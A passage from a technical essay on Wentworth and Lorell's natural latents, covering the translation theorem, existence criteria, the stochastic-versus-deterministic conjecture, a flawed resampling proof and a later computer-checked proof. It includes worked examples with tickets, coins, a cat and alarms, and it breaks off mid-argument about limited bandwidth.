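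Using X1 as a latent gives a legitimate generative model, though it sounds odd. Bob might imagine that the first ticket simply appears and the machine then prints a second ticket of the same colour. His latent would be a complete copy of the first ticket. That copy determines the colour, so Alice could still translate her latent into his model. If her latent were the cartridge number, she couldn't translate it, because nothing in Bob's model would distinguish the two red cartridges.

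The "only if" direction depends entirely on this freedom. If Alice knew that Bob's latent was also the cartridge number, her cartridge latent would be a function of his without being natural. The theorem therefore proves only that a latent that isn't natural can't be guaranteed to be a function of every possible Bob's latent. Real minds may use a much narrower range of latents, and most minds presumably don't explain one half of their data by memorising the other. Two such minds could share a concept that isn't a natural latent without contradicting the theorem.

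The assumption that Alice's latent mediates also matters, because without it she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but contains no information about the tickets.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. The cartridge number determines the colour but can't be recovered from it, so Bob may have latents that Alice can't express. For the guarantee to hold in both directions, both agents need natural latents, which will be equivalent by uniqueness. Even then, the theorem establishes only that a function exists, without bounding how hard it is to compute.

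### The premises

The full theorem has these premises:

- Alice and Bob each have a probability distribution over the observables and their own latent.
- They divide the data into the same X1 and X2.
- They assign exactly the same probabilities to every combination of X1 and X2.
- Alice's latent mediates between X1 and X2 in her model, and Bob's does in his.
- For the "if" direction, Alice's latent is also redundant.
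- For the "only if" direction, Bob may use any mediator at all, including X1 or X2.
- Both latents belong to a single joint distribution, so that H(Λ^A|Λ^B) has a definite value.

Mediation and redundancy need only hold approximately, because the bound includes a term for the error in each. The bound doesn't account for disagreement about the observables, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover agents whose predictions are close but not identical.

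All these conditions concern the agents' models rather than the machine. If Alice and Bob had the same mistaken beliefs about how often the machine prints red tickets, her latent would still be a function of his. The theorem also doesn't require the agents to have similar brains, senses or goals, or the observables to be far apart in space or time.

Wentworth and Lorell state the central theorem for any number of observables, but redundancy over two of them is enough, since observables that are all independent given Λ are also independent in pairs. The errors, however, depend heavily on how the agents group their data. A single flip reveals very little about a coin, so almost no interesting latent is redundant over 2,000 separate flips, but the median is nearly redundant over two batches of 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell likewise recommend splitting 1,000 die rolls into two halves.

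### Putting two models into one distribution

The joint distribution is the least obvious premise. Alice's and Bob's models each contain the observables and only its own agent's latent, so neither model gives a value for H(Λ^A|Λ^B).

In a version of the paper from March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell dealt with this by letting Bob import Alice's latent. He adds a variable to his own model and gives it the same distribution, for each possible value of the observables, as it has in hers:

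P[Λ^A | X, M^B] = P[Λ^A | X, M^A]

This fixes how each latent relates to the observables, but not how the latents relate to each other once the observables are given. That gap matters if latents can be random. Suppose Bob's latent is the colour together with a private coin flip, and Alice's latent is the same flip, reversed if the first ticket's serial number is odd. The tickets alone reveal nothing about Alice's latent, so it satisfies the weaker, stochastic version of redundancy. But someone who knows both latents can work out whether the serial number is odd, which they couldn't learn from Bob's latent alone.

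The March version ruled this out by assuming that the latents are independent given the observables. Alice can always ensure this independence by discarding her latent's value and drawing a new one from P[Λ^A|X], using random bits of her own. Wentworth and Lorell later called the result an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything". They based the September 2025 paper on deterministic latents instead. A proof from August 2026 connects the stochastic and deterministic definitions, replacing a flawed proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

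Deterministic latents avoid this difficulty. If the observables determine the value of Alice's latent, there is only one way to add it to Bob's model. The approximate version needs no extra assumption either. I(X1;X2|Λ^B) depends only on Bob's model, and H(Λ^A|X1) and H(Λ^A|X2) depend only on Alice's. The inequality holds for every joint distribution, so the bound is the same however one combines the two models. It requires only that some combination exists, which is true whenever the agents assign the same probabilities to the observables.

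Someone might still object to any probability distribution over the private variables of two separate minds. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a way to avoid one by replacing entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. The proof stays almost the same, but it now applies to the particular data and latent values the agents have, without a distribution over other possible values.

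## When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, so the theorems don't apply to them. Whether a pair has one depends only on the joint distribution P[X1, X2]. So if a natural latent exists for one agent, it also exists for any other agent who makes the same predictions about the observables, even if neither of them uses it.

### The exact criterion

Wentworth and Lorell give a criterion for the exact case. A deterministic constraint between X1 and X2 is a pair of functions that always agree:

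f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

For the machine that prints pairs of tickets, both functions could return the colour. An exact natural latent exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint.

To prove this, first suppose Λ is an exact natural latent. By redundancy, Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), so Λ is the value of a deterministic constraint. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. For the other direction, suppose X1 and X2 are independent given the value Λ of some deterministic constraint. Either observable determines Λ, so Λ is redundant, and it mediates by assumption.

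The criterion gives the joint probability table a distinctive shape. Suppose each ticket's serial number is equally likely to be odd or even, and ignore everything else about the number. The table for a pair of tickets is then:

| First ticket ↓ / second ticket → | Red, odd | Red, even | Blue, odd | Blue, even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, odd | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, even | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
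| Blue, odd | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Blue, even | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

All the probability lies in two blocks, one for each colour. Within a block, each row is a multiple of the others, because someone who knows the colour learns nothing about the second ticket from the first.

Blocks alone are not enough. Suppose we change the machine so that, three times out of four, the serial numbers in a pair are both odd or both even. The blocks stay where they are, but their cells now contain 3/16 and 1/16. The colour is still redundant, but given the colour, the tickets still have 0.19 bits of mutual information. A more detailed latent can't fix this, because an exactly redundant latent must have the same value throughout a block. If a red, odd ticket can appear with a red, even one, both must give the same value, and so must any other ticket that can appear with either of them.

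This reasoning gives a test for whether a finite table has a natural latent. If we link each value of X1 to every value of X2 that can occur with it, the values fall into connected groups. The label of the group, C, is redundant, and every other exactly redundant latent is a function of C. A natural latent is the largest redundant latent, so any natural latent must be equivalent to C. One therefore exists if and only if C mediates.

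### Two older measures of shared information

Information theorists studied both halves of this problem in the 1970s, as *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains. In 1973, Gács and Körner measured how much information two people could extract with certainty if each saw only one of the observables. This amount is the entropy of C. In 1975, Wyner measured the least information about the observables that an exact mediator can contain.

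A mediator with r values splits the joint table into a sum of r tables, each with rows that are multiples of one another. The smallest possible r is the table's nonnegative rank. Braun, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank*, note that researchers have revived Wyner's measure as a lower bound on the logarithm of this rank.

Mutual information lies between the two measures:

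H(C) ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ Wyner's common information

The gap on the left, I(X1;X2) − H(C), equals the mediation error of C, I(X1;X2|C). If the gap is zero, C is a natural latent and also the smallest mediator, so all three quantities are equal. Otherwise, no exact natural latent exists.

### Three small cases

The first case is two random strings of 2k bits that have the same first k bits and are otherwise independent. The table has 2^k blocks, and all the cells in them are equally likely. The shared k bits are an exact natural latent, and all three measures equal k. When k = 1, this is the original ticket table, with the colour as the first bit and odd or even as the second.

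If X1 and X2 are independent, the whole table is a single block whose rows are multiples of one another, so C is a constant. In this case, a constant is an exact natural latent. The translation theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that Alice can translate a variable that never changes.

The last case is two fair bits that agree 90% of the time:

| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
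| X1 = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Every cell is positive, so there is one block, and only a constant is exactly redundant. The bits share 0.53 bits of information, which a constant does nothing to explain. There is no exact natural latent, and the approximate candidates all have sizeable errors:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error, X1 | Redundancy error, X2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
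| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A hidden fair bit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The hidden bit is Wyner's best mediator. X1 and X2 are each a noisy copy of it, with an independent 5.3% chance of being wrong. The hidden bit contains 0.87 bits of information about X1 and X2 together, well over the 0.53 bits they share with each other.

A constant and a copy can each serve as a latent for any pair of observables. Alfred and Jeremy point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that some latent therefore always has an error no larger than the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). They also searched numerically for the best latent over two bits. When both bits were fair, its total error matched this bound. The bound is highest, at half a bit, when the bits agree about 89% of the time, so the 90% case is close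 to the worst. For longer observables, the bound can be far higher than the best latent's error. With the two 2k-bit strings, a constant and a copy each have an error of k bits, although an exact natural latent exists.

### How close an approximate latent can get

A little noise can rule out an exact natural latent while leaving a good approximate one. *Two classical answers* starts with two identical fair bits and then replaces the second with a fresh random bit 1% of the time. All four pairs of values then have positive probability, so the entropy of C falls from 1 bit to 0. The bits' mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits, however, and a copy of the first bit is still a natural latent to within 0.045 bits.

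Noise doesn't always do so little damage. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that holds for any latent over any two observables:

I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

Each term on the left is the information that one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. This is the redundancy error in the stochastic definition, and it can't exceed the corresponding deterministic error. If Λ is an exact mediator, the last term is zero, and the right-hand side is at least the gap between Wyner's measure and the mutual information. For the bits that agree 90% of the time, the gap is 0.34 bits.

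For two normally distributed observables, this gap approaches a full bit as their correlation approaches 1. An exact mediator then has a stochastic redundancy error of at least half a bit, on average, for each observable. Allowing some mediation error reduces the redundancy error, but when the correlation is very close to 1, at least one of the three errors must still be about a fifth of a bit or more. All three can be zero only if the observables are independent or each determines the other (a correlation of exactly 1 or −1).

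### Gas, dice and Markov chains

Wentworth and Lorell offer three examples of approximate natural latents, which they present as intuition rather than formal results.

For chunks of gas at equilibrium, the approximate deterministic constraint requires any two chunks to give almost the same estimate of the temperature. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within a couple of millionths of a degree. The criterion also requires the chunks to be nearly independent given the temperature, which Wentworth and Lorell attribute to chaos, as long as the chunks are not too close together. This is plausible, but they don't calculate the error in bits for either condition.

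The natural latent also depends on which chunks one compares. If two pistons of gas at different temperatures push against each other until they balance, a chunk from one and a chunk from the other share a pressure but not a temperature.

The die example shows how much the division into observables matters. Wentworth and Lorell first treat 1,000 rolls as 1,000 observables and note that any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias. The redundancy condition in their theorem is stronger. It requires each roll to determine the latent by itself, and a single roll reveals far too little about the bias to do that. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, but its mediation error across 1,000 flips of the coin is about 270 bits.

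Two large batches work much better. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses two batches of 1,000 die rolls and specifies the bias only "to reasonable precision", since no finite batch determines it exactly. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates that a second batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. Doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit.

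Rounding removes the excess detail but also some of the shared information. For the coin with two batches of 1,000 flips, suppose the latent records which of 16 equal ranges contains the first batch's proportion of heads. Its redundancy error is roughly 0.7 bits, mostly from coins near the edge of a range, and its mediation error is about 0.6 bits. With only two ranges, the latent records which side of the median the proportion is on. The redundancy error then falls to 0.058 bits, but the mediation error rises to about 2.9 bits.

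Longer batches are unlikely to remove these errors, because two long batches behave much like a pair of strongly correlated normal variables. Making each batch a thousand times longer would add about 5 bits to the 3.9 bits of information the batches already share, while the errors of a suitably rounded latent would stay about the same size. The bias is a good natural latent only in the sense that its errors become small relative to its content.

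The last example is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Wentworth and Lorell consider chains with a slow part, which almost certainly stays the same over some period, and a fast part, which mixes thoroughly in that time. They expect the slow part to be an approximate natural latent between the state at the start of the period and the state at the end.

Their argument is informal, but a small case is easy to calculate. Suppose a cat moves between two houses, each with two floors. Every minute it has a 10% chance of changing floors and, independently, a 0.01% chance of changing houses. At the start, all four places are equally likely. X1 is where the cat is now, X2 is where it is later, and the candidate latent is the house it is in now.

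| Time between X1 and X2 | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One minute | 0.53 bits | 0.0015 bits |
| One hour | almost 0 | 0.05 bits |
| One week | almost 0 | 0.99 bits |

After a minute, the cat is probably still on the same floor, so the house doesn't explain everything that X1 and X2 share. After an hour, the cat could be on any floor, regardless of where it started, but it is almost certainly still in the same house, so the house is a good natural latent. After a week, the cat's position is nearly independent of where it started, so a constant works better than the house, with a mediation error of about 0.01 bits. The natural latent for the same process therefore depends on the time period, which someone has to choose.

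### Is there always a largest redundant variable?

Even when no natural latent exists, there might be a best substitute for one. In the exact case, C is that substitute, because it contains all the information in any exactly redundant latent. In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that something similar holds in the approximate case.

Their conjecture uses the stochastic definition of redundancy. For a given tolerance ε, the conjecture is that a single variable Ω is nearly redundant and contains nearly all the information about the observables that is in any latent Γ whose redundancy errors are at most ε. "Nearly" means within a small multiple of ε, and a factor of 2 or 3 would have been enough. They wanted the result partly because it would make natural latents easier to compute.

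The conjecture is false in this form. A commenter on the bounty suggested a counterexample made from many independent pairs of noisy bits, but left one step unproved. That step follows from the reasoning about connected groups.

Let X1 be a string of n fair bits, and let X2 be a copy in which each bit has a 0.1% chance of being flipped. Any single bit of X1 is redundant to within 0.011 bits, because the matching bit of X2 nearly always equals it. Ω would therefore have to contain almost all the information in every bit of X1. But Ω must also be nearly redundant, and its redundancy error is at least the sum of its errors for the n pairs of matching bits. If the total error must stay below a fixed limit, the error for at least one pair must approach zero as n grows.

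For that pair, Ω must have nearly the same distribution when the two bits are 00 as when they are 01, since otherwise X2 would add information about Ω for someone who knew X1. By the same argument with X1 and X2 swapped, the distribution must be nearly the same for 01 as for 11. Ω therefore reveals almost nothing about the pair. It leaves nearly a full bit of uncertainty about a latent it was supposed to contain, and that uncertainty is about 88 times the tolerance of 0.011 bits. Making flips rarer can make this ratio arbitrarily large, so no constant multiple of ε is enough.

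Another entrant later reached the same conclusion with a long string that X2 usually copies in full but occasionally loses altogether.

A weaker conjecture might still hold. One version would let a latent's permitted error grow with the amount of shared information it contains. A copy of X1 has an error of 0.011n bits but contains n bits, so its error per bit is the same as for a copy of a single bit. Another version would cover only distributions with a sparse, hierarchical structure, which may be common in the physical world. Neither version has been proved. Wentworth and Lorell had also hoped to use the original conjecture to turn stochastic natural latents into deterministic ones, but the August 2026 proof of that result does not depend on it.

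## Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell have defined natural latents in two ways. Their original, stochastic definition allows some uncertainty about the latent to remain even when all the observables are known. Their 2024 essay *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* added the stricter deterministic definition, which the translation theorem relies on. From April 2025 to August 2026, nobody could prove that a good stochastic natural latent always comes with a good deterministic one.

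### Two sets of errors

Each kind of natural latent has three errors. For a stochastic natural latent they are

I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2)

and for a deterministic natural latent they are

I(X1;X2|Λ), H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2)

The mediation error is the same in both lists, but the redundancy errors differ. I(Λ;X2|X1) is how much X2 would add to what X1 already reveals about the latent. H(Λ|X1) is all the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing X1. An identity connects them:

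H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2)

The last term is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing both observables. A deterministic error is therefore never smaller than the matching stochastic error, and the two are equal when the latent is a function of the observables.

A reader's comment below *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an everyday example. Suppose a mirror fogs up and your skin gets goose pimples exactly when the temperature is below 15°C. If you see the mirror is foggy, looking at your skin adds nothing to what you know about the temperature, so all three stochastic errors are zero. But you still can't tell whether it is 5°C or 10°C, so the temperature is not a deterministic natural latent, although whether it is below 15°C is one.

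### Why noise spoils uniqueness

Any two deterministic natural latents over the same observables are functions of each other, at least approximately. Stochastic natural latents lack this property, because attaching random noise to one yields another natural latent.

Suppose that, for the machine that prints pairs of tickets in the same colour, Alice's latent is the colour together with k coin tosses of her own, and Bob's is the colour together with k tosses of his. The tosses are independent of the tickets, so the three stochastic errors, I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2), all stay at zero. Yet H(Λ^A|Λ^B) = k, because Alice's tosses are independent of Bob's latent. Small stochastic errors therefore don't limit how badly a translation can fail. Small deterministic errors do, since the tosses add k bits to both H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2).

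When the errors are exactly zero, noise is the only difference between the two kinds. Recall that C is the label of the connected group that a pair of values belongs to, and that it contains all the exactly redundant information. If Λ is an exact stochastic natural latent, then X1 alone, X2 alone and the two together all give the same probabilities for Λ:

P[Λ|x1,x2] = P[Λ|x1] = P[Λ|x2]

These probabilities must be the same throughout a connected group, so Λ is independent of the observables given C. Λ also determines C, because a mediator determines every redundant latent. Λ therefore consists of C and some noise that adds no information about the observables. Since the observables are independent of each other given Λ, they are also independent given C. So C is an exact deterministic natural latent.

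This argument fails when small errors are allowed. A single rare pair of values can join two groups into one, which changes C completely but hardly changes the errors of Λ.

### Finding natural latents in data

Stochastic natural latents have a practical advantage because their three conditions treat X1, X2 and Λ alike. Each variable must mediate between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points out that a researcher can therefore search a dataset for three measured variables with this property. Any one of them is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two, so the researcher doesn't need to guess at hidden variables.

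One example is the number of heads in each of three batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. Any two of these counts share about 3.9 bits of information, but only about 0.21 bits once the third is known. The third count is therefore a stochastic natural latent over the first two, with a total error of about 0.62 bits. The coin's exact bias has a larger total error because its two redundancy errors are about half a bit each.

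The third count would fail the deterministic test. Someone who has seen the first batch still has about 6 bits of uncertainty about how many heads the third contains, because most of the digits in a count are noise. Real measurements are usually noisy too, so a search for measured variables that determine one another would miss most of the structure that measurements share.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted to combine the two definitions by finding stochastic latents in data and then extracting a deterministic latent to use in the translation theorem. To do this, they needed to know that a deterministic latent would exist whenever they found a stochastic one.

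### The bounty

In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists with all three errors at most ε, then a deterministic natural latent also exists, and they wanted its errors to be about 2ε or 3ε. The bound on those errors had to hold for any ε and shrink to zero as ε did.

The obvious approach is to round the latent, for example by dropping the later digits of a coin's bias. Rounding lowers the redundancy errors but raises the mediation error, so a proof would have to show that some level of rounding always keeps both small. Wentworth thought this was one of the best ways to tackle the problem, but it doesn't cover every latent, because some stochastic latents have only two values and can't be rounded this way.

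There is another way to see what a proof must do. The total of the three stochastic errors equals

I(X1;X2) + 3·I(Λ;X1,X2) − 2·I(Λ;X1) − 2·I(Λ;X2)

so it depends on the latent only through three amounts of mutual information. A function of the observables that matched Λ on all three would have exactly the same errors, and for a function of the observables the stochastic and deterministic errors are equal. The difficulty is that a random latent can take any value in a continuous range for these amounts, whereas two finite observables have only finitely many functions.

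### A proof by resampling

Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of their own in August 2025, with a factor of 9. It had two stages.

The first stage is resampling. Throw away the value of Λ and draw a new one, Λ', using only X2:

P[X1,X2,Λ'] = P[X2] · P[X1|X2] · P[Λ'|X2]

where P[Λ'|X2] is the same as P[Λ|X2]. X1 now adds nothing about Λ' for someone who knows X2, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argued that the other redundancy error could be at most 9ε. The formula treats X1 and Λ' in the same way, so swapping their roles gives the same limit for the mediation error.

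The second stage uses Pareto optimality. A latent is Pareto optimal if no change to it would reduce one of its errors without increasing another. Wentworth and Lorell took a Pareto-optimal latent at least as good as Λ' on every error, and used calculus to show that if two of its values can both occur with the same value of X2, they must give identical predictions about X1. Merging two such values doesn't increase any error. Once all such values are merged, each value of X2 occurs with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2. Its deterministic errors now equal its stochastic errors, which completes the proof.

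For the mirror and the goose pimples, Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be roughly a latent with two values, one for temperatures at which the mirror fogs and one for the rest.

### The flaw

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood tried to improve the factor of 9. After about 20 hours of work on the proof, they found a mistake in the resampling stage, which they reported in October 2025 in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

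The factor of 9 comes from adding three distances and squaring the total. KL divergence isn't a distance, since the divergence from P to R can be large even when the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R are both small. But when two distributions are nearly the same, the KL divergence between them, using natural logarithms, is about twice their squared Hellinger distance. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities, so Hellinger distance behaves like ordinary distance. Wentworth and Lorell linked the distributions they wanted to compare by three steps, each with an average length of at most √(ε/2). The whole path is at most 3√(ε/2) long, and twice the square of this is 9ε.

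Wentworth and Lorell had to make the errors tiny to use this approximation. If one keeps the real value of Λ with a small probability p and otherwise replaces it with a constant, every error shrinks by the factor p. A scaled-down version of any latent that broke the 9ε limit would also break it, so they concluded that they needed to check only tiny errors.

However, scaling makes the probabilities small without making them similar. If P gives an event a probability of 1% and Q gives it 0.01%, the KL divergence from P to Q is 2.2 times the Hellinger approximation. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand doesn't change that factor, because P's probability is still a hundred times Q's. With more extreme ratios, the approximation can be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor.

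The mistake matters because resampling can increase an error without limit. For example, suppose two alarms are nearly always silent. With probability b both sound, and with probability b only the second sounds. The latent is a copy of the first alarm. Its only error comes from the times when the second alarm sounds. These have probability 2b and leave one bit of uncertainty about the first alarm, so the error is 2b bits.

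Now we resample the latent from the second alarm. Whenever the second alarm sounds, a fair coin decides whether the latent's new value is "sounding". With probability b/2, the new value is "sounding" although the first alarm is silent. Given only that the first alarm is silent, a new value of "sounding" has probability of about b/2, so its surprisal is about log(2/b) bits. The resampled latent's error is therefore roughly (b/2)·log(1/b), which is ¼·log(1/b) times the original error. This factor is about 10 when b is one in a trillion, and it grows without limit as b shrinks.

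Gillen and Harwood's first counterexample also had a ratio above 10, and they assumed for a full day that the result was a numerical error. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own searches and dismissed them for the same reason. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood found other counterexamples in which the ratio has no upper limit.

The problem was less serious than Wentworth and Lorell first thought, when they were more than 80% confident that they were facing "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". They had written their September 2025 paper entirely in terms of deterministic latents, so its theorems didn't depend on resampling. The counterexamples didn't refute the conjecture either. In the alarm example, the original latent is a function of the first alarm, so it is already a deterministic natural latent with an error of 2b.

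### Attempts at a repair

Lorell tried changing how he measured error. At the end of October he proved a resampling theorem for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(P‖Q) = ½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M), where M = (P+Q)/2

M gives every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no outcome can cause more than one bit of extra surprise. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so the three-step path works without any approximation. If one resamples from X1, the new latent's remaining redundancy error is at most

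(2√ε1 + √ε2)²

where ε1 and ε2 are the original redundancy errors in the new measure. If the two are equal, this is 9 times either of them, the factor that Wentworth and Lorell had originally claimed. A similar limit holds for the mediation error.

However, the translation theorem counts entropy in ordinary bits, and a small Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. In the alarm example, resampling passes the new test only because Jensen–Shannon divergence limits the penalty for a near-impossible event. Lorell wasn't sure whether he and Wentworth should switch measures.

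They also proved a weaker result, with some help from a language model. If one resamples a latent from X1 and then again from X2, the KL divergence from the original joint distribution to the final one is at most I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2). This limits how much the joint distribution changes when the new latent replaces the old one, but it doesn't limit the new latent's own errors, which the conjecture concerns.

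Gillen and Harwood looked for counterexamples to the conjecture and reported in January 2026 that they had found none. They compared the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent with the same sum for the best stochastic latent. For two observables with two values each, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic total. For observables with three values each, the highest reliable ratios were about 1.79.

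The ratio of 1.82 occurs for two fair bits that agree about 89% of the time. For bits that agree 90% of the time, the best deterministic latent is a copy of one bit, which has a total error of 0.47 bits. A stochastic latent can reduce the total to 0.27 bits. When the bits agree, it takes their shared value 96% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it takes either value with equal probability. Its mediation error is 0.06 bits, and its redundancy errors are 0.10 bits each. If the bits agree no more than 75% of the time, a constant appears to be the best latent of either kind.

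Alfred and Jeremy came close to a full proof for two fair bits. They showed that no small change would improve their best stochastic latent, but they didn't rule out a better one that was very different. For larger observables, their only evidence came from the searches, which often got stuck on latents that weren't the best.

### The computer-checked proof

Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models that write proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem covers any joint distribution over two finite observables, however many values they have. It states that some function Γ of the observables satisfies

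I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ K · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)]

for every latent Λ, with K = 1,771. The same Γ works for all of them, so it can't be much worse than even the best stochastic latent.

A computer-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement if someone translated the theorem into code incorrectly. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, without seeing Lorell's version. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof also covers that researcher's version.

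The proof does little to explain why the theorem is true. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, and he still wants a simpler proof that shows how to construct Γ. Trying every possible Γ is impractical, since the cells of even a 16-cell table can be grouped in about 10 billion ways.

Contributors using language models have since reduced K to 698 and then to 96. Others have looked for lower bounds on K by searching for distributions in which every deterministic latent is bad. One result shows that K must be at least 1.948, so the searches that stopped at 1.82 had missed the worst cases. The smallest K that works is therefore between 1.948 and 96.

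Another Lean proof, written mainly by GPT-5.6, extends the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number. It covers latents recoverable from each observable alone, as the translation theorem requires, and also latents recoverable only from all the observables but one, such as the bias of a die when the observables are 1,000 separate rolls.

### A stronger version that is false

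The theorem bounds only the total error, so Γ may have a much larger mediation error than Λ. One researcher hoped for a stronger result, in which Γ would have no more mediation error than Λ and redundancy errors at most a constant times those of Λ. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, produced a counterexample to this stronger result.

Suppose X1 and X2 are fair bits that disagree with probability q, and Λ reveals X1 with probability t and is otherwise blank. The mediation error is (1−t)·I(X1;X2), because the bits are independent given Λ only when Λ reveals X1. The redundancy errors add up to t·h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of an event with probability q.

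Γ must have a mediation error no larger than this, so it can't be a constant, whose mediation error is I(X1;X2). Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors that total at least h(q). To see why, we can arrange the four possible pairs in a ring (00, 01, 11, 10), where neighbours share either their first bit or their second. Whenever Γ differs between two neighbours, the shared bit alone doesn't determine Γ, which adds h(q)/2 to the total. A function that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring, so the total is at least h(q). That is 1/t times the total for Λ, and t can be arbitrarily small.

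For example, with q = 10% and t = 1%, Λ has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and redundancy errors totalling 0.005 bits. A constant has no redundancy error, but its mediation error of 0.531 bits slightly exceeds the limit. The next best choice is a copy of one bit, which has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, about a hundred times Λ's total.

The counterexample relies on time-sharing. Λ acts as a copy of X1 some of the time and as a constant the rest of the time, which a function of the observables can't do. The counterexample fails if the errors are added together, because Λ's total is a weighted average of the copy's total and the constant's, so at least one of them has a total no larger than Λ's. It also fails if Γ's mediation error may be slightly larger than Λ's. If it may be twice as large, the ratio of the redundancy errors in this example never exceeds 2. Versions of the claim that allow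 such slack may still be true.

### What the constant is worth

Suppose a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. This is already very good, about as good as a copy of one of two fair bits that differ once in a thousand times. The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most K × 0.01 bits. The deterministic total has to be about 0.1 bits or less to guarantee that translations succeed at least 95% of the time, assuming that Bob's latent mediates exactly.

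| K | Deterministic total guaranteed by a stochastic total of 0.01 bits | Stochastic total needed to guarantee 0.1 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,771 | 17.7 bits | 0.00006 bits |
| 698 | 7.0 bits | 0.00014 bits |
| 96 | 0.96 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 1.948, if this proves to be enough | 0.019 bits | 0.05 bits |

A limit of 17.7 bits is useless for small examples. A constant latent has a total error of 1 bit for the tickets and 3.9 bits for the two batches of coin flips, so its error is already below the limit. Even with K = 96, the limit is almost as large as the constant's error for the tickets.

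For the batches of flips, the best stochastic latent mentioned above has a total error of 0.62 bits, so with K = 96 the theorem's upper bound on the error of a deterministic latent is 60 bits. Rounding the proportion of heads to one of 16 ranges gives a total error of about 1.3 bits, roughly twice the stochastic total. For a particular latent, calculating the errors of a rounded version is therefore more informative than applying the theorem.

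The theorem is more useful for large observables, because K doesn't depend on their size. If two observables shared 1,000 bits and had a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits, some deterministic latent would have a total error of less than 1 bit. But nobody has calculated errors that small for a realistic case, such as two chunks of gas. Lorell expects the true constant to be between 2 and 5. If so, an error of 0.01 bits would become at most 0.05 bits, and researchers could search for stochastic latents knowing that a deterministic one almost as good exists.

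## The argument from the theorems to shared concepts

The translation theorem guarantees that Alice's natural latent is a function of Bob's latent, but Bob may have no variable like hers. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to think that many minds will use natural latents anyway, one based on limited bandwidth and the other on robustness. They state each in a single sentence at the end of their paper, present both as things "we should intuitively expect", and say that convergence wasn't the paper's main focus. The case is stronger than this brief treatment suggests, because much of it follows from the theorems.

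### Limited bandwidth

Suppose a system sees X1 and has to predict X2, and all the information it uses must pass through a narrow channel on the way. Call the message in the channel M. Since M depends only on X1,

H(X2|M) − H(X2|X1) = I(X1;X2|M)

The left side is how much worse the system predicts with M than it could with all of X1. The right side is M's mediation error. A system that loses no accuracy must therefore use a mediator, and every mediator determines the natural latent Λ if one exists. A mediator's entropy is at least I(X1;X2), and an exact natural latent's entropy equals I(X1;X2), so an exact natural latent is the lowest-entropy message that loses no accuracy.

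Suppose each ticket from the machine that prints same-coloured pairs has a 30-bit serial number. Sending the whole first ticket takes 31 bits and sending only its colour takes one, but either message lets a receiver predict the second ticket equally well. A system with a one-bit channel can match those predictions only by sending the colour, however it labels the two colours.

A wider channel leaves room for other information. If M has b bits more entropy than I(X1;X2) and a mediation error of ε, then

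H(M|Λ) ≤ b + ε

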